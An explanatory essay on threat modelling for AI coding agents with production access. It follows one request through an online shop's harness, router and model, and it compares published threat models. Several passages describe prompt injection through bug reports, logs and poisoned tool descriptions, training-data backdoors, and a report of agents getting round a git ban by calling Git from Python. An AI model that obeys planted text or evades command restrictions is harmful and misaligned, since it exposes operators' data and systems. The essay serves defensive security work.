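# Threat Modelling for AI Coding Agents with Access to Production Systems

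## What does a threat model of a coding agent with production access describe?

A threat model is a written description of a system, what could go wrong with it, and what its owners plan to do about it. A coding agent is a language model combined with a program, called the harness, that runs the model in a loop and executes the commands it outputs to write, test or deploy software. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor are examples of harnesses. Early coding assistants suggested code that had no effect until a programmer accepted it. An agent with production access can change the live software, databases and cloud accounts that a business runs on, so a bad command does damage immediately.

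Different companies often make and control different parts of such an agent. The vendor makes and updates the harness. The model provider runs the model and returns its output. Between the harness and the model provider there may be a router, a service that forwards requests and can read and alter them. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and gives it access to the organisation's systems. A developer works for the operator and directs the agent or approves its actions. Most of the work in such a threat model is establishing what each party can do, and the easiest way to find out is to follow one request.

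### The path of one request

The running example is an online shop whose developers use an agent to fix bugs and to run changes on the live orders database. The harness, the router and the model come from three different companies, and a fourth, the cloud company, hosts the database. The agent's commands use a cloud key, a secret string that the cloud company accepts as proof of permission. The shop issued the key so that the agent could alter the database, but the key also permits deleting the database.

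A checkout starts failing for customers whose delivery notes run past 200 characters. The repair is small and only requires widening the column that holds the notes.

1. A developer types the task into the harness. The developer is in charge of what the task asks for.
2. The harness builds the model's input. Around the developer's sentence it packs the vendor's standing instructions, the shop's own instruction file, parts of the source code, a customer's bug report and the recent error log. The vendor is in charge, since its code selects the material, although outsiders wrote some of that material and could have planted instructions in it (prompt injection).
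3. The harness sends the input to the router, which passes it on. The router company decides whether it arrives unchanged.
4. The model provider runs the model on whatever arrived and returns text. This time the text contains a proposed command, one that widens the column in the live database. Nothing at the shop has changed yet.
5. The text comes back through the router, which gives the router company a second chance to read or alter it, now with a command inside.
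6. The harness checks the command against its permission rules and, depending on those rules, shows it to the developer and waits. Vendor, operator and developer share this step.
7. A shell, the program that executes typed commands, runs the command on the shop's machine. The operator is in charge, because it chose the account the shell runs under and what that account can reach.
8. The command presents the cloud key. The cloud company's software checks what the key permits, and the operator is in charge of what that is.
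9. The database changes. The harness adds the result to the model's input and the loop starts again.

The check at step 6 is awkward because it depends on three parties. The vendor wrote the code, the operator set the rules, and a developer, who may be tired, gives the answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code*, that harness requires explicit permission before it modifies files or runs commands. But the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the software-security non-profit OWASP, warns that many developers switch on automatic acceptance, and the agent then works with the developer's full permissions. In that case, nobody performs the check, even though step 6 is still part of the documented process.

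One way to grade agents is by how much a person still approves. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 primary studies, defines six levels of autonomy, from L0 (autocomplete) to L5 (an agent that starts work by itself). At L3 the agent runs commands while a person supervises and approves either individual commands or just the risky ones. At L4 the person sees only the finished outcome. The levels describe how somebody uses an agent, so the same product can be used at either level. Production first appears in the scheme at L4, but the shop's agent can reach it at L3 too, because its shell has access to the cloud key. It seems safer to record what an agent can reach separately from what a person approves.

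Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, do roughly that. They describe an agent's authority at level *k* with three sets:

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

The first set holds the tools that only read, the second holds the tools that can change something, and *G* holds the gates that the agent cannot bypass, such as policy checks, approvals and rollback rules. Bilal and colleagues also separate proposing a change from executing it, so a system may be able to draft a change but not apply it. For the shop, the read set contains source files, logs and database queries. The write set contains "edit code", "alter the orders table" and also "delete the orders database", which the shop would leave out but the key allows. *G* may be empty, because a prompt that a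 developer can switch off can be bypassed. Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or execute actions, as the shop's agent does.

One company may hold several of these roles. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer around the model that provides tools and manages what the model sees. Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model, so Anthropic is both vendor and model provider. In a one-person business, the operator and the developer are the same person. Listing the roles separately is still useful because they carry different capabilities. A vendor can ship an update that runs on the shop's own machine with file access and a shell, while a model provider can change only the text that comes back. A threat model that lists a company with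 both roles only once will probably omit one of these capabilities.

### Who counts as the operator

"Operator" needs a warning, because a threat modeller will soon meet documents that use the word for somebody else.

The EU's AI Act uses "operator" as a collective name. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), the term is this broad so that common provisions can cover everyone while each role keeps its own duties. The definition is unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. Under the Act, the shop is a deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority. The companies that sell it the harness and the model are providers, and all three are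 operators.

Model developers use "operator" for a customer, typically a business. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models defines operators as those who develop on Anthropic's platform and users as the people who interact with what operators build. If the shop's model came from Anthropic, the harness vendor could well be the operator in this sense, and the shop's developer only a user.

The threat model of Apache Magpie (2026) is narrower still. Magpie is a set of agent instructions and tools that open-source maintainers run inside a harness on their own workstations to handle security reports, code review and releases. The threat model lists the operator as trusted, and defines the operator as the maintainer who runs the harness, owns the machine and approves every change. At the shop, that person is the developer. A shop that copied this trust assumption but used "operator" to mean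 the organisation would be trusting the entire organisation, while Magpie's threat model trusts only one person in that role.

### The parts of a threat model

Before listing the system's parts, a threat model defines what counts as the system. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson gives six meanings of the word. The narrowest is a single component, and the wider ones add, in turn, the operating system, applications, IT staff, internal users and management, and customers and other outsiders. Vendors and evaluators mostly use the narrow meanings, while a business usually cares about the widest. A harness vendor may therefore be right that its sandbox (an enclosure that limits what the agent's commands can reach) is secure, even though the shop's system is insecure because it includes a developer who approves everything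 by reflex.

W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft by the web's main standards body, has usable definitions of most of the parts. An asset is something of value to one or more stakeholders. The shop's assets include the order records, the cloud key and the ability to take orders. Stakeholders are all those who can affect the system or be affected by it. They include the shop's customers, who don't know about the agent but whose addresses are in the database.

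A security property is a statement about the assets that must stay true. The shop might begin with two:

- Nothing deletes live order data without a developer's approval.
- Customers' names and addresses go only to companies that the shop has approved for the purpose.

Writing down the second one exposes a problem. The error log that the harness added to the input at step 2 may contain a customer's address, and it went to the router company and the model provider before anyone at the shop had approved anything. A well-written property also includes the conditions under which it holds. Apache Magpie's maintainers promise that every state-changing action waits for the operator's explicit confirmation, provided that the harness's prompts are on, and they name a change without a prompt as the symptom of a breach. Their list of settings includes harness modes that skip the prompts. They do not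 support these modes for state-changing actions, except in one development tool that runs inside its own sandbox, and they add that nothing detects the setting at runtime.

The threat model then lists the parties and what each can and cannot do. These abilities show which attacks are possible, which a label such as "sophisticated attacker" does not. Magpie's "malicious reporter" can write any email body, headers and attachments, but cannot read the private issue tracker or see the agent's internal state. A customer of the shop can put any text into a bug report but has no access to the key. The router company can read and rewrite everything that passes between harness and model but cannot log in to the shop's machines. The list can also include parties who mean no harm. Magpie's includes a "negligent insider", a member of the security team with full access to the tracker, whose goal its maintainers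 give as "none".

Assumptions are conditions that must hold for the rest of the model to be valid. W3C recommends asking what threat would appear if each assumption were false. Magpie's maintainers assume that whoever reviews the agent's code fixes is competent and acts in good faith. They note that a reviewer who approves fixes without checking them in effect makes a supervised agent autonomous, which their model does not cover. At the shop, the deleted database is the threat that appears if the developer doesn't read each command before approving it.

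Exclusions record the threats a team chose not to analyse. Magpie's maintainers exclude a malicious operator, a malicious harness or model provider, an attacker who already runs code under the operator's account, and anyone able to break the encryption of web connections. Those choices are defensible for a volunteer project. But W3C insists that ruling a threat out of scope is not a response to it. If the shop excludes the router company from its threat model, the router can still rewrite a command.

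### Four questions, a diagram and six kinds of threat

Adam Shostack's *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) organises threat modelling around four questions. The first is "What are we working on?", the next two are about what could go wrong and how the team will respond, and the last is "Did we do a good job?"

Shostack is particular about the wording of the opening question, and the "we" in it matters here. He argues that all threat modelling is done from some perspective and works better when that perspective is explicit. In a separate paper, *Who Are “We”?*, he compares people who create a system with people who analyse one that others made, and who differ from the creators in their information, skills and choices. The shop is in both positions. It designed the database, wrote the permission rules and issued the key, and can change all three right away.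 It had no part in making the harness, the router or the model, and mostly knows only what their makers publish about them.

The usual aid for the first question is a data-flow diagram. Shostack's 2008 paper *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* lists its four elements: processes, which are running code; data stores, which hold data at rest; data flows, which carry information between the others; and external entities, which Shostack defines as "things outside your control". Microsoft added trust boundaries, the places where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. In the shop's diagram, the shell is a process, the orders database is a data store, and the developer, the router and the model provider are external entities. The harness is harder to classify because it runs on the shop's machine but receives updates from its vendor. The shop should draw the harness as a process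 and the vendor as an external entity, with an arrow from the vendor to the harness for the updates, because the analysis would otherwise miss the vendor.

Jha and colleagues draw five boundaries for coding agents in general: between human and agent, agent and model, agent and tools, local machine and cloud, and agent and the wider ecosystem of packages and plugins. The shop needs a sixth, because the router company sits between its agent and its model. W3C's definition suits this case better than Microsoft's older one, since it also puts a boundary wherever different authorities or responsibilities meet. The router has no higher privilege on the shop's machine than the model provider has, but it belongs to a different company, which is enough for a boundary under W3C's definition.

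STRIDE helps answer the second question, what can go wrong. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal Microsoft memo, introduced it as a list of six kinds of threat, whose initials form the name. Microsoft later applied it by going through the diagram element by element and asking which of the six apply. The shop has an example of each.

| Kind of threat | At the shop |
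|---|---|
| Spoofing | Somebody who has copied the cloud key acts on the database as if they were the agent. |
| Tampering | The router changes the returned command so that it removes the column instead of widening it. |
| Repudiation | Agent and developer use the same key, so the log cannot show which of them deleted a record. |
| Information disclosure | The error log carries customers' addresses to the router company and the model provider. |
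| Denial of service | The column change locks the orders table at the busiest hour and the checkout stops. |
| Elevation of privilege | A customer's bug report steers the agent into using a key that the customer could never have obtained. |

The locked table involves no attacker, but it still counts as a threat. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect, and kept the word "attack" for what a malicious intruder does. Their supplement to the six threat categories includes the "rogue administrator", though they observed that the harm is more often unintentional and comes from someone doing everyday work with administrator's rights. An agent that widens a column using a key that can delete the database fits this description. The supplement also lists "trust abuse", where software from a trusted source violates its user's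 privacy, intentionally or not, so the method's founding document already covered suppliers who do harm without malice.

Shostack acknowledged STRIDE's limits in 2008. He did not claim that the list applies universally, since Microsoft had tuned it to the kind of flaw it issues updates for. For the shop, the weak point is probably that the categories sort threats by effect and give little information about who caused them. "Tampering" covers a hostile router, a misled model and a careless developer, and the shop should respond differently to each.

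The third question is what to do about each risk. Shostack's options are to mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer it, and the Microsoft paper ranked redesign first. The shop could remove the key's permission to delete the database, which would eliminate one of its worst outcomes without having to judge anybody's honesty. It could also require a second approval for destructive commands (mitigation), or write liability into the router contract (transfer), which would compensate the shop for a lost database but not restore it.

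The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners, words the last question as whether "we" did a good *enough* job. Shostack mildly disagrees with this wording, which he thinks makes sense for beginners but draws attention away from the long term. An agent gives his view some support. One of the checks in the Microsoft paper was whether the final diagram reflects the final code, and at the shop the vendor can change the harness after the diagram is finished.

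### Trusted and trustworthy

Nearly every threat model sorts its parties into trusted and untrusted. Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* defines a trusted component as "one whose failure can break the security policy" and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail, definitions he credits to the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency. In this sense, "trusted" is more a warning than the praise it suggests in everyday English. For example, an NSA employee seen selling key material to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet is trusted but not trustworthy, assuming nobody authorised the sale.

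Under this definition, the shop can trust the router without ever having decided to. To find out whether it does, suppose that the router does the worst thing in its power and check whether a security property breaks. For example, the router could replace the returned command with one that deletes the database. Because automatic acceptance is on and the key permits deletion, the command would run and the data would be lost, so the router is trusted. The answer also depends on the property. If the shop removes the key's permission to delete, the router can no longer destroy the database by that route, but it can still read customers' addresses. Each property therefore has its own list of trusted components, called its trusted computing base.

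Published threat models do not always follow this usage. Apache Magpie's maintainers call the model a "semi-trusted executor" because it follows instructions but can err, and outside text can steer it. In Anderson's terms, a model cannot be semi-trusted for a given property, because its failure either can break that property or cannot. The maintainers' term expresses doubt about how the model will behave, which is doubt about its trustworthiness. They address trust in Anderson's sense by putting checks outside the sandbox to decide whether a proposed command runs, so that certain properties should hold even if the model misbehaves.

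Nobody can know in advance that a component won't fail, so in practice "trustworthy" has to mean that there is evidence it won't, such as tests, audits, a long record, or a design that outsiders can inspect. The two scales are independent. If a well-tested component has no power over the orders database, its quality hardly matters to the shop's first property. Another component can have complete power over the database even though the shop knows nothing about it beyond a price list and the terms of service, and the router may well be in that position.

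## How should each party be classified?

The shop's first property is that nothing deletes live order data without a developer's approval. Both the developer and the router company are trusted for this property, because either could break it. Classifying both as trusted is correct but doesn't help the shop decide what to do, because training might stop a developer from approving commands unread but wouldn't stop the router company from rewriting them.

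A single label also hides what the shop relies on each party for. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a method for proving which model produced an answer. In its threat model, users trust a model provider with the text of their requests, but not with the choice of model or the output. Similarly, Apache Magpie's maintainers trust that a response over a verified encrypted connection comes from GitHub, which hosts their code, but they don't trust its content, because a stranger may have written the bug report inside it.

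### Five questions to ask of a party

NIST, the American standards agency, has a guide to risk assessment that already goes beyond one label. According to The Art of Service's *Threat Source and Event Identification*, a summary of the guide, assessors describe adversaries by capability, intent and targeting, and list user errors, equipment or software failures and environmental events as separate sources of threat. But one company can be several of these sources at once. The router company could cheat, suffer a break-in and make mistakes, all in the same week. It therefore seems better to ask the same five questions of every party:

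1. What can it reach?
2. Would it gain from doing harm?
3. Could someone else take it over or compel it?
4. How often does it make mistakes?
5. Can the operator see what it did, and undo it?

Reach includes everything a party could do or fail to do, with or without permission. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) notes that a model provider can see code and data, send malicious commands to the agent, raise prices and end the service. A price rise is hardly an attack, but it could stop the shop's agent as surely as an attack could.

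Whether a party would gain depends on the act. A model provider would gain nothing by deleting the shop's orders, but it could save money by charging for a large model and running a small one. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) presents a method for identifying models from their one-word answers to trivial requests. Bruckner argues that this incentive is built into the market, because smaller or less precise models cost much less to run and the risk of detection has been low. The paper cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave output statistically incompatible with the original model. In Bruckner's own measurements, 10 of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model differed about as much as different models do.

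It is unclear how many of these providers were cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents another method for detecting substitution, points out that honest providers choose their own randomness settings, standing instructions and serving software, usually without documenting them. An audit that compares a provider with a single reference copy can wrongly flag those choices as fraud.

An honest company can still do harm if someone else gains control of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditing model providers, gives the example of a malicious employee who adds a backdoor to the training data and removes it from the data after training. The customer cannot detect the backdoor while its trigger is unknown. A court could also order a provider to hand over stored requests, regardless of what its managers want. A party's classification can also change suddenly. Vyskočil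 and colleagues warn of software packages that turn malicious in a minor upgrade after earlier versions were trustworthy.

The shop's own records are the best evidence about mistakes, because error rates vary so much from task to task. In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a compiler check each piece of model-written code before running it. It rejected 8.6% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's code on a research benchmark and 22.4% in simulated retail customer service. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected 3.2% on the retail tasks and 89% on telecom tasks. These are small, cheap models, and stronger ones probably do better. These figures also leave out code that compiles but does the wrong thing, which would hurt the shop most.

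Whether the shop can detect an act is separate from whether it can undo it. If the router rewrote a command, the harness's log would show the altered command as if the model had written it. If the router company copied customers' addresses, the shop would see no sign of it, and nobody could call the copies back. A deletion is easy to notice, but the shop can reverse it only if it has a backup that can't be deleted with the cloud key.

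Model substitution is harder to detect. With about 120 one-word queries, Bruckner's test wrongly rejects 10.6% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 10.6% of substitutes. The full set of questions lowers both rates to 7.3%. A provider that substitutes on only a small share of requests is even harder to detect. *API-TAIL* treats this as the economically relevant case because the provider saves money while most answers stay genuine.

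### Semi-honest, covert and malicious

Cryptographers have their own grades of dishonesty. They come from secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust one another compute a joint result from private inputs. In an auction, for example, the bidders might want to learn who won without revealing the losing bids. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, describe the two traditional grades and add one between them:

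- Semi-honest adversaries follow the protocol correctly, but try to learn more than they should from the messages they receive.
- Covert adversaries may deviate from the protocol in any way in an attempt to cheat, but do not want to be "caught" doing so.
- Malicious adversaries may behave in any way at all.

Aumann and Lindell had companies and institutions in mind whose honesty nobody can assume, but which cannot afford the embarrassment and lost reputation of exposure. They define cheating as achieving something that would be impossible if a fully trusted outsider did the computation and handed out only the results. Their definition has a number called the deterrence factor, *ε*, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a strategy for cheating would succeed with probability *p*, then the honest parties must detect it with at least this probability:

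$$\Pr[\text{detection}] \ge \varepsilon \cdot p$$

With *ε* = 1, the honest parties always detect cheating. The definition guarantees a chance of detection but doesn't assume that the adversary fears it, so whoever uses the protocol has to judge whether that chance is enough to deter cheating. An adversary who takes the risk may still get the private data or falsify the result. In the strictest of Aumann and Lindell's three versions of the definition, an adversary caught cheating learns nothing. They compare the weaker versions to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest.

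Their protocol shows how an operator can buy more or less detection. One party sends *ℓ* scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one to check them, then uses the remaining copy. Someone who corrupts a single copy escapes only if it is the one left unopened, which has probability 1/*ℓ*. The protocol also splits each bit of input into *m* random shares to prevent another form of cheating. Together these give

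$$\varepsilon = \left(1-\frac{1}{\ell}\right)\left(1-2^{-m+1}\right)$$

With three copies of the garbled circuit and three input shares, the chance of catching a cheater is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. With ten of each, it is about 0.9. Protocols that withstood malicious adversaries were much less efficient for all but small computations.

The right grade for a hosted model service depends on the act being considered. When the concern is the provider reading the shop's data, the shop should treat the provider as no more trustworthy than semi-honest, meaning that it runs the right model and returns its true output but may study whatever it receives. Cryptography protects against such a party by hiding the inputs. The shop sends its inputs in clear text, so it can only send less or choose its provider more carefully.

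The covert grade fits model substitution well. Bruckner's adversary is "economically rational" and tries to cut serving costs without detection. The shop alone may not deter it much, because losing one small customer is a modest penalty. An auditor who tests on behalf of many customers and publishes the results would deter it more.

The shop should plan for a malicious party when a command could delete the database. The covert grade offers little assurance here because it relies on deterrence, which suits small gains that a company would want to collect repeatedly. A single deletion does its full damage even if the shop identifies the culprit within the hour, and an intruder in the provider's systems may not care about the provider's reputation.

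Protection against a malicious provider can require a lot of computation. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the overhead of cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an answer at 1,000 to 10,000 times. Its own method instead tries to make it unprofitable to substitute another model. The provider commits to a record of the model's internal activity while serving each request, and an auditor can later demand parts of it. A provider that ran a substitute can either submit the substitute's record, which the auditor should detect, or also produce the advertised model's record. Producing the advertised model's record takes about as long as honest service, to within about 3%, so the provider saves nothing. The shop can't use either method to determine whether a command is safe to run, because the right model can also produce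 a bad command.

### Where published threat models put the same parties

Designers classify the same parties differently in six threat models from 2026. Besides Magpie's and LACUNA's, these include the threat model for Terok, an open-source environment that Vyskočil and colleagues built for running coding agents in containers (isolated compartments on a computer). *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) surveys attacks on agents in general. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a layer that decides what a company's agents may do. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) separates the model from the software that carries out its commands.

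| Threat model | Place of the model | Relied upon | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Magpie | "Semi-trusted executor" | The maintainer at the keyboard, the harness, and model providers for approved classes of data | A malicious operator, harness or provider |
| Terok, by Vyskočil and colleagues | Untrusted, as is the code it writes | The host machine, the container and the safeguards outside it | Escape from the container, and whether the vendor's model is trustworthy |
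| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Weights (the model's learned numbers) trusted, output untrusted | Sandbox, storage for secrets, and checks on commands | Most deliberate acts by insiders |
| LACUNA, by Zhao and colleagues | Arbitrarily faulty | The compiler, the runtime and the surrounding program | Misuse of permissions that the task needs |
| Tallam | Alignment out of scope, actions restricted | The layer that makes the decisions | Compromise of that layer, and hardware attestation |
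| PARALLAX, by Fokou | Fully untrusted | The engine that executes commands | Compromise of the pipeline that delivers the engine |

Magpie's maintainers describe eight personas. Six are hostile outsiders or sources of corrupted software: a malicious reporter, a hostile public contributor, a network attacker, a hostile repository, a compromised dependency and a compromised distribution source. The other two are a "steered agent", which can write any command after reading planted text, and a negligent insider, who can loosen the sandbox by accident.

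A registry lists the models that may see private mailing-list content, and a gate stops the task if the model in use isn't listed. Magpie's checks on a steered agent apply to any command the model returns, so they also offer some protection against a malicious provider, but nothing protects the private content if an approved provider leaks it. Leaving a malicious harness out of the threat model creates a larger gap than leaving out a malicious provider, because the harness displays the approval prompts and enforces the sandbox. If the shop borrowed Magpie's command guard, the guard would inspect Git and GitHub commands and a few kinds of program launch, but not database commands.

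Vyskočil and colleagues define five scopes: the developer's machine, the container, the site that hosts the code, the model provider, and everything else. They add four safeguards. The container confines the agent, and a firewall blocks unapproved outgoing connections. The agent works on a separate copy of the code, which a person reviews before forwarding anything to the original. A vault inserts keys into outgoing traffic so the agent can use them without seeing them.

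They also name a "vendor trust risk", in which the vendor can read all prompts and files and run arbitrary commands on the user's machine. They place the trustworthiness of the vendor's model out of scope and say that no check guards against the provider. They advise keeping another provider or a self-hosted model in reserve. This would help if the provider closed or raised its prices, but it would not protect addresses the shop had already sent. The orders database would belong to "everything else", where the firewall decides by destination. Once a developer has allowed the database's network address, the firewall can let through deletions as well as queries.

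Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the model's weights in the trusted computing base, but also call the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation. The two positions are consistent if validation is imperfect. If it stopped every dangerous command, corrupted weights could not break the security property, and the weights would not belong in the trusted computing base. A shop that rents its model therefore depends on weights it has no means of checking. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also assume that developers don't deliberately give an agent root access, meaning unlimited rights, to production servers, and add "one hopes!" The shop's key comes uncomfortably close to root access because it can delete the database.

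LACUNA has separate defences for an honest model that makes mistakes and for a hostile one. The compiler guards against mistakes by rejecting a whole piece of code if it uses a missing tool or returns the wrong kind of value, so no half-finished action runs. Zhao and colleagues guard against a hostile model by limiting the code to the tools and data that the developer made available to it. They tested this second defence with AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in material the agent reads. The attacker succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with one model and 1 of 949 with another.

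The model could still misuse a permission that the task needs. If the shop gave the model a function that could only widen columns, the model couldn't delete anything with it. But if the function ran any database command supplied as text, the compiler would accept a command to delete data as ordinary text.

Tallam counts malicious users and insiders as adversaries, but Magpie's maintainers trust the person who runs the harness. Fokou treats the agent most strictly, but excludes attackers who compromise the pipeline that delivers the execution engine. The shop receives its harness through a similar pipeline, so this exclusion would leave one of the shop's most powerful suppliers out of the analysis. Magpie's maintainers include this threat because their project currently accepts changes that no second person has approved.

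All six rely on the software that restrains the model, and in most cases the designers wrote that software themselves. An operator who installs it should ask the five questions about its makers too.

### The shop's parties, step by step

The shop can now classify its own parties as follows:

1. List the parties by role, and give a company with two roles two rows.
2. Pick one security property and write down the worst thing each party could do to it, including doing nothing. Cross out the parties that cannot affect it.
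3. For each act that remains, ask whether the party would profit, and grade the party as semi-honest, covert or malicious for that act. If it has no reason to do harm, write "none".
4. Name anyone who could take the party over or give it an order it must obey. If there is such a person and the damage would be permanent, plan for malice whatever the grade in step 3.
5. Write down an error rate from the shop's own records, or "unknown" if there are none.
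6. Write down where the act would show up, how soon, and what would restore the earlier state.
7. Choose a defence, starting with any that reduces reach. Then repeat the steps for the next property, and again whenever a product, contract or permission changes.

The table combines the results for both of the shop's properties, assuming automatic acceptance is on and the key permits deletion. The entries on gain and error are judgements that the shop would have to check against its contracts and logs.

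| Party | Reach | Gain from harm | Takeover or compulsion | Mistakes | Seen and undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Directs the agent and can switch off approvals | None, barring a grudge or a bribe | Stolen laptop or password | Likely when approving by habit | Shares a key with the agent, so the log cannot separate them |
| Shop's administrators | Key permissions, rules and backups | None, barring a grudge or a bribe | Stolen administrator account | Few, but they can last for years, like the broad key | Settings are easy to inspect and correct before an accident |
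| Vendor | Files and commands on the shop's machine, through updates | Possibly from collecting data, none from deletion | Tampered update, rogue employee, legal order | Unknown | The shop sees that an update arrived, but rarely what it changed |
| Router company | Reads and rewrites all traffic with the model | From a cheaper model or from selling data (covert) | Break-in, rogue employee, legal order | Unknown | Altered commands look like the model's, and copying is invisible |
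| Model provider | Reads the input and chooses the returned text | From a cheaper model (covert) | Break-in, rogue employee, legal order | Unknown | Substitution shows up only in tests, and copying is invisible |
| Model | Can propose any command | Hard to establish, so plan for any output | Anyone whose text enters the input | Regular, and dependent on the task | Commands appear in the log, but run at once |
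| Cloud company | The database itself | None from deletion | Break-in, rogue employee, legal order | Probably rare | Deletion is obvious, copying is not |
| Customer who reports a bug | Text in the model's input | Possible, through fraud or theft of data | Anyone can pose as a customer | Harmless by themselves | The report stays on file, but a planted instruction is easy to miss |

The reach column is the quickest to improve. If the shop removes the key's permission to delete the database, six of the eight parties lose their easiest way to destroy it: the developer, the vendor, the router company, the model provider, the model and the customer. They could still damage it with a permitted command, such as one that removes a column from a table. For the second property, stripping addresses from the error log before the harness reads it would keep them from the router company and the model provider.

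### Whether intent should count

One could object that the list should leave out the question about gain and a threat model should record only abilities, because nobody can know a supplier's intentions and a party's abilities determine how much damage it can do. Vyskočil and colleagues come close to this view when they write that an agent can act as a loyal servant or as a virus, and that the two are technically the same, differing only in the assumed intentions. The documentation for Magpie's command guard has a similar line: "an injected instruction and an honest mistake are treated identically".

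Work in safety engineering also supports this. Engineers have traditionally separated safety from security by intent, with safety covering accidents and security covering attacks. *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020) proposes a single definition for both and methods for analysing them together.

The objection is right for some defences, because they work or fail regardless of motive. A key without permission to delete the database prevents deletion whether a thief, a court or a confused model asked for it. As an example of a weak rule, Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that got around a ban on the `git` command by calling Git from a Python script, which a well-meaning agent can do as easily as a hostile one.

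But other defences work against one cause and fail against another. In Magpie, a negligent insider and a malicious operator can both loosen the sandbox and override the tool that removes private details. Magpie's maintainers protect against the negligent insider with that tool and with confirmation prompts, which give a careless person a second chance to notice a slip. They exclude the case of a malicious operator, who would just switch both off. The two have much the same abilities, so intent must explain the different treatment.

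Audits of model providers have the same problem. A fixed list of test questions will expose a server that runs the wrong model by mistake. Bruckner also considers a provider that recognises published test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. Catching this provider takes fresh questions that look like ordinary traffic, which an operator worried only about mistakes wouldn't need. In LACUNA, the compiler's error messages go back to the model so that it can correct its code. A hostile model could use the same messages to learn which code the compiler accepts, so protection against it has to come from the limits on its tools.

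A contractual penalty may deter a provider that is tempted to use a cheaper model, but it doesn't bind a court that compels the provider to act, and it won't deter an intruder. The shop is better protected against both if the provider holds less of its data.

I think the objection therefore gets the order right but goes too far in dropping the question.

If the shop defended against malice everywhere, it would have to either pay for proofs that make every answer at least a thousand times as expensive or give up checking its model. The shop can estimate what each party stands to gain by looking up prices, contracts and ownership. That estimate may be wrong, and it becomes irrelevant if the party is taken over. Low gain can justify a cheaper check on actions the shop can undo, but it cannot justify leaving a supplier able to destroy the database.

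## How do outside attackers reach production, and what does that make the model?

A customer who reports a bug can only send text, but the agent that reads the report can use a key that lets it delete the orders database.

Besides filing bug reports, an outsider can publish a software package whose description the agent reads before installing it, or a web page that comes up when the agent searches for an error message. Logs are easier to overlook as a route. If the shop's error log records the overlong delivery note that broke the checkout, anyone who places an order can write into the agent's input without contacting the shop.

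### From planted text to a command

Prompt injection follows the same steps as an ordinary repair. The attacker leaves text where the agent will find it, and the harness later adds it to the model's input beside the developer's task (step 2). The harness can label the parts of the input, and model developers train their models to give some parts priority over others. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls such measures best-effort heuristics because none guarantees that the model will ignore the attacker's text. If the attack works, the model returns a command that serves the attacker (step 4). With automatic acceptance on, the shell runs the command under the shop's account (step 7), and the cloud company's software receives a valid key (step 8).

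A ban on following any instruction found in data would also stop the agent from doing its job. A developer who asks for a bug fix usually wants the agent to follow the customer's steps for reproducing the bug. An agent also has to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use the tool.

Planted text can manipulate an agent without containing any instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe tool descriptions that include "canonical examples" of how to call the tool. An agent that copies a poisoned example does what the attacker wants. They expect that truly separating instructions from data would stop a large share of injections but not all of them, because any data a model uses must influence its output.

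The attacker can also practise before the attack. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an outsider who publishes a malicious tool and tunes its name and description so that agents choose it and hand over their users' conversations. The attacker tests wordings on simulated users, using their own copy of the same agent product. The method stayed effective when the victim's agent ran a different model from the one used for tuning. An attacker could therefore discard hundreds of failed wordings without the shop seeing any of them.

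### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The directory also contained the company's billing records, and one user gave the compiler the name of that file. The user had no permission to overwrite the billing records, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the records were lost.

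Hardy finds no line of code to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when someone else gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler acted on behalf of two parties, with some authority from each, and had no way to specify which authority to use for which file.

The shop's agent is in a similar position. The shop gave it a key for one purpose, but a customer can write text that directs it to use the key for another. The cloud company's software checks only that the key is valid, just as Tymshare's operating system checked only what the compiler was allowed to do.

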